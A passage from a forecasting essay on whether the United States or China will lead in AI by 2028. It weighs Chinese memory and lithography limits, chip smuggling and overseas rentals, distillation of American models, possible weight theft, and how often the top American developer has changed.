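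The 4% figure for Huawei's share includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory and the 1% figure excludes them, so the two don't show a decline. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9. Its advantage in total compute therefore narrows only from about 200 times to 100.

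Epoch AI puts Chinese memory two generations behind, but Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts CXMT only one product generation behind the Korean company SK Hynix, with the next generation, HBM4, planned for 2027. Futurum agrees that memory is limiting Huawei's output, and a SemiAnalysis estimate supports this. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Huawei's output could therefore rise fast if memory became plentiful. Even so, Epoch AI finds that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

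### Lithography limits China later

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the immersion type, which shine the light through a layer of very pure water, can make 7-nanometre-class chips, but they have to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and costly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns and are the practical route to better chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them all out of China. SMIC's densest process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

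In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate when China could replace foreign lithography machines with its own. To count, the Chinese machines must be in large-scale commercial use, not just prototypes, and make 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV or chips of 5 nanometres and below with EUV.

One of its two methods compares whole industries. The world took 23 years to go from the first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020. The same interval ends in 2038 if China's effort began with its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there. China's reported 28-nanometre immersion prototype resembles ASML's systems of 2007,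 when ASML was eight to 11 years from the goal.

| Milestone | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV in mass production at 7 nm | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Chinese EUV in mass production at 5 nm | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

The ranges come from different choices of starting point and are not confidence intervals. They also rest on essentially one company's experience. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, hires former ASML engineers, steals trade secrets, and has a state fund that aims to invest $48 billion in chips. It could be slower because its suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals are less experienced, and because chipmakers avoid domestic machines whenever they can use ASML's.

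Earlier dates usually refer to easier milestones. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government wants its EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, though sources told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), 38 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 80%. A company can offer a machine for sale long before anyone mass-produces chips with it. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial for 13 years.

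Chinese-made lithography machines are therefore very unlikely to affect who leads in 2028. Access to ASML's older machines could matter more. Chinese factories still buy some immersion DUV machines legally and depend on foreign engineers to maintain those they have. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would ban sales to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies, and would also ban servicing the machines they already have. The servicing ban could reduce Chinese output by 2028, while the sales ban would mainly limit later growth.

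A blockade of Taiwan would threaten chip supplies to both China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States. That estimate covers each country's whole economy, so it is weak evidence about which country's AI developers would suffer more. But it weakens any argument that China could easily withstand a blockade because it already has fewer advanced AI chips.

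### Licensed and smuggled chips

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for export there. The Commerce Department issued its rule in January. According to Forkast, officials review each sale of chips that fall below set limits on processing power and memory speed, and exporters must meet conditions including laboratory checks and caps on shipments.

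IFP estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times what China could make itself in 2026. AI Frontiers put the maximum at two million, because the rule lets Chinese buyers purchase half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a million would increase China's end-of-2025 total of 1.9 million H100e by about half. IFP's ratio now looks too high, since Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, though most of that depends on foreign or slower memory.

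Actual sales seem to have been far below the rule's ceiling. Applicants must certify that exports will not reduce supply to American customers, and each Chinese customer can reportedly get no more than 75,000 chips. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to discourage purchases. A 2026 headline in Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, whereas Bernstein analysts had put it at 66% in 2024. A forecaster should therefore count chips delivered rather than chips announced as approved.

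American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Trade statistics suggest that there were other cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

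Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had come to believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Smuggling embarrasses Nvidia and invites stricter rules, so his admission is stronger evidence than his earlier doubts. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, and that senators intend to keep investigating. The hearing did not change any rules, but stricter checks on Nvidia's customers have become more likely.

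### Chips rented abroad

Chinese developers can also rent advanced American chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance do in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that they probably prefer the region because the US government can watch data centres in America more easily. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not used it.

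That changed on 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was already late.

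The effect of doubling the interval between releases depends on whether Moonshot keeps improving at the same rate. If it did, its best model would be only three months older on average. If each release instead brought the same improvement as before, the company's average pace would fall from 13.8 ECI points a year to 6.9, and its gap to the frontier would grow from about 13 points now to 27 by the end of 2028, or nearly two years of progress at the usual American pace.

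The first case is closer to the expected effect of a compute shortage, since the company would have fewer chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. But it assumes that Moonshot loses all access to chips abroad and finds no substitute. The rule requires licences, so its effect depends on how many the Commerce Department grants and how well the department can identify the real customer behind a rental contract. According to The Business Times, *The New York Times* found that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

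Early signs suggest that the rule has had some effect. Asian data centres have approached American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The price may have fallen because data centres lost Chinese customers, though new supply could also explain it.

### Could the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

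Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company cannot buy is a possible sale for Huawei, which expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Sales pay for research, and customers who have no alternative help find the faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in The Wire China cites leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware as proof that China can build competitive systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has gone further, claiming that China is "right behind us", which Epoch AI disputes. Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, so it gains if American officials believe that export controls are pointless.

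The argument is weak for 2028, though strong for the 2030s. Huawei lacks the memory to meet existing demand, so more demand will not produce many more chips in the next two years. China also began subsidizing its chip industry years before the controls. Forkast expects China's production capacity to exceed its demand by 2028, but this is hard to reconcile with the memory figures unless Chinese developers want much less compute than American ones.

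Training a model is harder on Huawei's chips than running one, and Huawei's record in training is poor. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, China can train large models on its own chips, though not necessarily frontier ones.

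### Can efficiency make up for scarce chips?

China's record since 2023 is the best evidence that a country can make up for a shortage of computing power. New AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a sevenfold disadvantage is equivalent to being just over two years behind. Yet the best Chinese models trail by about five months, so something else has made up for about 20 months of the gap.

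Efficient design helps explain how Chinese laboratories compete with American ones despite having less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories towards models that need less compute and towards Chinese chips, which now run popular models and have begun to train some. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the popularity of Chinese open-weight models because it hosts them. Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation also contribute. American companies use much of their larger supply to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in national totals.

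Anthropic answers that finding efficient methods also takes chips. American developers can also adopt the methods that Chinese laboratories publish and run them on more chips. Both points are right, but neither explains why the lag stayed so short despite such a large compute gap.

The compute ratio is therefore a poor guide to the size of the lag. Changes in the ratio may help predict whether the lag will grow or shrink, especially now that American rules and companies are restricting both rented compute and distillation. If these restrictions work, Chinese developers would have to find even larger efficiency gains just to stay five months behind.

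### Could electricity limit the United States first?

China generates more electricity than the United States and builds power plants faster. The United States has to power far more chips, and American companies already feel the strain. According to a headline beside 何's report, a shortage of data centres is holding back Meta AI's expansion abroad. Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment, though it would probably not derail the build-out.

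Spare Chinese electricity is of little use without chips to run on it, as the AI Futures Project points out in its case for an American lead. The project does not expect energy to be a big obstacle in 2027 or 2028. Newer chips also do more with the same power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. Nvidia is trying to sell upgrades, but the new chips would ease power constraints even if the true gain were half as large.

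Only severe power shortages could change the ranking. Even if shortages halved the compute the United States added, it would still add three to four times as much as China. The risk grows after 2028, when China may have more chips of its own and American developers will have used up the sites easiest to connect to the grid.

### What should move a forecast by the end of 2027

Analysts already expect some of these numbers to change, so a forecaster should respond to how far each one differs from its expected value. For example, if Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, that should change the forecast little, because it is roughly what McGuire predicted. The thresholds below are judgements, set far enough from the expected values that ordinary estimation errors should not trigger them.

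| Indicator | Expected by the end of 2027 | Wider American lead more likely if | Close contest or Chinese lead more likely if |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of new AI compute | About 10% | Below 6% | Above 15% |
| Huawei's output in 2027, compared with Nvidia's | About 2% | Below 1% | Above 4% |
| CXMT's HBM production | 55,000 wafers a month | Below 35,000 | Above 80,000 |
| Nvidia chips legally delivered to China in 2027 | Well below a million | Almost none | More than a million |
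| Chinese use of overseas data centres | Reduced by the November rule | The US refuses most licences and shell companies lose access | Licences become routine, or a trade deal suspends the rule |
| Moonshot's major releases in 2027 | One or two | None | Two, both close to the frontier |
| Training on Chinese chips | Models well behind the frontier | Leading laboratories still depend on Nvidia | A model within 5 ECI points of the frontier |
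| American share of new AI compute | 75% to 80% | Above 80% | Below 65%, with chips waiting for electricity |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | Tests and small-scale use | No change for 2028 | Mass production at 7 nm, which matters mainly for the 2030s |

Several of these indicators will move together. More Chinese memory production means more Huawei chips and a larger Chinese share of new compute, so a forecaster who raised China's chances separately for each indicator would count the same evidence three times.

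Moonshot's releases deserve more weight than any single chip estimate because they show whether a chip shortage is affecting Chinese models. If China's share of compute fell below 6% but Moonshot still released two models close to the frontier, the most likely explanations would be better methods or chips that the estimates had missed, and the forecast should still favor a close contest. If Moonshot released nothing major in 2027 and other Chinese laboratories also slowed down, a wide American lead would become much more likely, even if Huawei had doubled its output. Most chips that arrive after mid-2028 will be too late to train a model for release that year.

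## Tracking how followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their chip supply would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only six months behind the American frontier when it launched in October. That figure is based on an ECI score of 162, which a reader cites in a reply on the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level on 23 April. The score is one point higher than Moonshot's usual pace implied, and it cuts China's official ECI lag in early December from nine months to seven and a half.

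### Home-grown and derived capability

Some of what keeps Chinese developers close would survive a break with the United States, and some would not. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call the two parts home-grown and US-derived. Home-grown capability comes from a country's own chips, researchers, data and algorithms. The derived part has several sources, and all of them leave the follower with work to do:

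| Source | What the follower gains | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Worked answers to train on | Its own reinforcement learning |
| Published research | Methods, or proof that something is possible | Experiments to make it work |
| Returning staff | Unpublished know-how | Experiments, with fewer dead ends |
| Bought data and training tasks | Material that experts prepared for the leader | The training itself |
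| American models used as research assistants | Faster coding and analysis | Supply chips for the experiments |
| Stolen methods | The leader's recipe | A full training run |
| Stolen weights | A finished model | Supply chips to run it |

tilmanr and Schaeffer also count smuggled chips as US-derived. The border is blurred in places, since American developers read DeepSeek's papers too.

### Inventing and copying methods

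Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips could keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both gain equally, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays as far behind as before.

DeepSeek has invented compute-saving methods of its own, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades several of a model's answers against each other. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, which gives an advantage to those with more chips. OpenAI and Google, which had many chips, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks American developers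 are more likely to innovate faster.

A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers move to the United States for the computing power and the colleagues as well as the salaries. Most of those who go to American institutions stay, according to Epoch AI, so the flow of talent favours the United States on balance. But even a few who return can save a Chinese laboratory months of failed experiments.

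Money and chips don't guarantee a place near the frontier. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, but Raschka found that its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Reproducing a known result is easier than discovering it. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team had only a rough idea of how AlphaFold worked, but its program scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold scored 90%. DeepSeek released a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first, and Epoch AI very roughly estimates that DeepSeek used a tenth of the training compute.

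Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot just copy a finished training recipe.

Chinese developers may also buy data that the leaders paid for first. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* collects anecdotes from Beijing in early 2026. In one, an American laboratory pays about $10 million for expert-labelled data and gets one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If such deals are common, part of the Chinese companies' lag is the time they spend waiting for the exclusive period to end and then training on the data.

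The same people said that Moonshot and Zhipu had built earlier models on DeepSeek's open models. AI Proem could not verify this. By the autumn Moonshot was well ahead of DeepSeek, so it cannot have been just waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

### What distillation transfers

A developer distils a stronger model by training its own model to predict the best of the stronger model's answers. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and making 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

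American companies use distillation too, usually to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widespread in the year's frontier models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models shows what carries over. It took about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. The sizes below count only the parameters that are active for each token:

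| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. Distillation can transfer a style of reasoning with little compute, but it transfers broad knowledge much less well, especially to a small model. A distilled model's scores on a few popular tests may overstate its overall ability.

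Distillation also leaves out reinforcement learning, the most expensive part of modern training. The model itself has to generate the attempts that this stage rewards, which takes most of the computing power. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly gives a model a head start before this stage. It helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics of the CritPt test. As reinforcement learning has grown, distilled data has contributed less to the finished model.

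Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that the company could train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay American ones. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself, so Millidge has some interest in playing down the practice, but the R1 experiment is good evidence for the argument.

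### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested output from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June, describing Alibaba's campaign as the largest known against Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

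In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought the figures together in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It counted at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
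| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

All of these numbers come from Anthropic, and SCSP says nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic sells the model in question and uses the accusations to argue for chip controls. But only Anthropic can see the traffic, and it says it traced some accounts to particular researchers.

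The campaigns were large enough to matter. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's equivalent training set. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. His estimate assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and at that rate Alibaba would have collected roughly 290 to 720 billion.

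The amount of data doesn't predict who has the best model. Anthropic alleges more than eight times as many exchanges by Alibaba as by Moonshot, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the ECI. It alleges nearly four times as many by MiniMax as by Moonshot, yet MiniMax is not among the ten leading developers. This suggests that how a company uses the data matters more than how much it has, though the evidence is weak because the counts cover different periods and only one American model.

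Chinese companies have said little in public, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific. Reuters reported the exchange in November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), along with its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Government documents encouraged the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not direct anyone to use American models.

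### How much of the catching up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese models trail American ones by a regular interval because each one follows a cycle of distillation and release. But Epoch AI tentatively believes that the gap in compute between the two countries has also stayed roughly constant, which could explain the steady lag without any copying.

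The timing also doesn't settle whether distillation narrowed the gap. By SCSP's approximate reading of the ECI, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025, while distillation was becoming more common. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering made real gains and that the convergence does not prove what caused it.

Some of that engineering is public. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a large system for generating practice tasks for agents, followed by reinforcement learning. Zhipu built software called slime to speed up reinforcement learning for GLM-5. Lambert also points out that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it; K3 launched 37 days later.

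Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, thanks to distillation and other improvements. With the world's AI computing capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year, a threefold cut would save a follower about 14 months. That estimate is probably too high for a frontier model in late 2026, because the evidence comes from smaller models and reinforcement learning now plays a larger part in training. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, who had reason to make the benefit sound large, put it at six to nine months.

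The delay of Zhipu's next flagship is the first real test. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it did not. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the November rule on overseas compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards may therefore have delayed the model by about a month so far, and the compute rule could delay it by more. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

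In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design makes it perform like models with two to three trillion. If that is true, Zhipu found a way at home to match those models with far fewer parameters, just as the American route was closing.

Because the safeguards and the chip rule arrived together, a late or disappointing GLM-5.5 would not by itself show which was responsible, but the pattern of its scores might. If Zhipu kept up in coding but fell further behind in newer fields such as research physics, the loss of distillation would be the more likely cause, since a chip shortage should hurt performance in every field.

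ByteDance's founder reportedly rejects distillation, and the company's models have fallen behind those of its peers. One company is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that distillation saves developers months and that they can still build strong models without it.

### Can a follower overtake the leader by copying?

A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer true in every area, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Lambert points to a precedent at Anthropic, where the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

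So a student model can pass its teacher, but only with something the teacher did not supply, such as more reinforcement learning or a better design. To lead overall, a Chinese developer would also have to pass the leader's next model, which it has not seen. Epoch AI concludes that, of its three routes, only home-grown innovation could take a follower past the frontier. Copying still makes this easier because it brings the follower close enough that one good idea could put it ahead.

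Some leading Chinese researchers have been cautious about their chances. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap with the United States may be widening. The then head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at "20% or less", according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox in January 2026. Both spoke before Kimi K3 and worked at the time for companies that wanted more chips.

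### The gap if the United States slowed down

If American developers slowed down, as Amodei has proposed, their current lead over China would be a poor guide to their new one. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the size of that new lead is what matters for pacing, and that it depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown.

Suppose again that American developers halve their pace to 7 ECI points a year, starting from Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026, while Moonshot starts from 162 in October. If a share *d* of Moonshot's progress comes from the United States and slows in proportion, its usual pace of 13.8 points a year becomes:

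13.8 × (1 − *d*/2)

By 31 December 2028 the American frontier would be at 189:

| Share of Moonshot's progress that is US-derived | Moonshot's new pace | Moonshot's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 points a year | 192 | China ahead by 3 |
| A quarter | 12.1 | 188 | Tie |
| Half | 10.4 | 185 | United States ahead by 4 |
| All | 6.9 | 177 | United States ahead by 12 |

The table probably overstates the United States' position, because Moonshot could keep learning from models already released. If half of Moonshot's progress came from copying, and copying slowed only once it had caught up, it would draw level in July 2028. After that, its own work would add 6.9 points a year, compared with 7 for the United States, and the two would be tied at the end of 2028.

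Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives a way to guess the share. It estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times faster at equal capability. If research speed translated directly into ECI points, a Chinese laboratory would gain about 7.4 points a year on its own. The rest of Moonshot's pace, a little under half, would be derived. Both the estimate and the inference are rough, but they make the middle rows of the table more plausible than the extremes.

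Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down, because its lead in compute will last longer than its lead of a few months in research. The 1.9-fold advantage in research speed is close to the square root of the 3.5-fold advantage in research compute. If that relationship holds, an American laboratory could halve its research compute and still work about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. Abu Baker argues that a short pause would give up even less, since a month of American progress is worth only about 1.2 of the 12 points.

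Parrack's argument is weakest in its comparison between single laboratories. The AI Futures Project says a fivefold national advantage would give the United States a lead of only three to six months because both countries' chips are spread over many companies. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips while American companies kept theirs separate, it could remove much of the advantage that Parrack relies on.

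### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the finished model at once. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 but still doesn't catch up completely, because it lacks the chips to improve the model as fast as its American owner does. In its defence of the scenario, the AI Futures Project also expects China to steal both methods and weights and still trail by three to six months through 2028.

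Forecasters who discuss theft mostly treat it as a serious possibility without giving odds. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can take most of it overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he argues that the leading laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined government. That makes theft possible, but it is little help in estimating how often theft will succeed. A forecaster can treat a successful theft as a separate event with a small yearly probability. At 5% a year, for instance, the chance of at least one success in two years would be just under 10%.

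The date of a theft matters as much as its likelihood. At the usual pace of progress, weights stolen at the start of 2027 would be 28 points out of date by the end of 2028, unless the thief had improved them. Weights stolen in November 2028 would still be almost up to date on 31 December.

A theft might not show up in the rankings. A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it in secret, and the stolen copy would still count as American under a question that assigns each model to its developer's country. Outsiders might notice only later, if Chinese models began to improve faster than their chips and published methods could explain. Stolen methods would be even harder to detect, and they would stay valuable longer because a developer could use them in every later training run.

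## Judging whether one developer will pull ahead

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level on the ECI, so neither company was clearly ahead. Leads have usually lasted a few months. The main reason to expect a longer lead by 2028 is automated AI research, which might let the company with the best models improve them faster than its rivals can. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and much of that speedup seems to come from using its own models.

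### Nine changes of lead

The September data from Epoch AI give a score and a release date for every major model since GPT-4. They show which developer had the top ECI score in each period:

| Developer | Took the lead on | With | Margin | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 points | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
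| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 84 by 1 September |

The lead changed hands nine times in three and a half years. The nine completed periods in the lead lasted 131 days on average. At that rate, the lead would change about six more times between December 2026 and the end of 2028.

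Most of these changes were tiny. Only o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning model on the list, beat the previous best by 3 points or more. The other eight changes would count as ties under the rule for the 2028 country question.

The lead also kept returning to OpenAI, which held the top score for 80% of the period. Its spells in the lead lasted 204 days on average, against 41 days for the completed spells of Anthropic and Google. A guess that the leader on a random day between March 2023 and August 2024 would also lead two years later would have been right 83% of the time. But that figure mostly reflects one long run by OpenAI, and it is weak evidence about 2028 now that Anthropic has caught up.

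Epoch AI's list leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. If its score was 161, as scaling01 estimated, Anthropic led for 16 days until GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and the list is missing two changes of leader. If the score was about 163.5, Anthropic had already led for two months when Fable 5 appeared.

### The five American developers

The same data show how much each company's best model improved in a year. The last column counts the releases that beat the company's own previous best:

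| Developer | Best score, 1 September 2025 | Best score, 1 September 2026 | Gain | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 | 5 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 | 3 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 | 3 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 | 3 |

Anthropic released a new best model every two months and rose from fourth place to first. Google's position was probably better than it looked, because its best listed model came from the cheaper Flash line and Gemini 4 had not yet been released. But in the autumn, Gemini 4 Argon still trailed the leader by 8 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

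Meta shows how fast a rich company can recover. On 7 April 2026 its best model was a year old and scored 133, which the frontier had passed 19 months earlier. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 and was less than five months behind the frontier. Anyone who argues that a one-year lead will last has to explain why another rich company that has fallen behind could not do the same.

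Anthropic and OpenAI lead even though they rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Their competitors control more of their own supply: Google designs its own chips, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, has the largest AI data centre in the world. This suggests that research skill has mattered more so far than owning chips or data centres. Google is also one of Anthropic's suppliers, so it has a say in how many chips one of its strongest competitors can get.

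Revenue is helping Anthropic with this problem. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put OpenAI's revenue growth in spring 2026 at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. If both rates held for another year, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's. No company can grow tenfold a year for long, and new customers use chips as well as pay for them. But Anthropic can now outbid competitors for capacity it could not have afforded in 2025.

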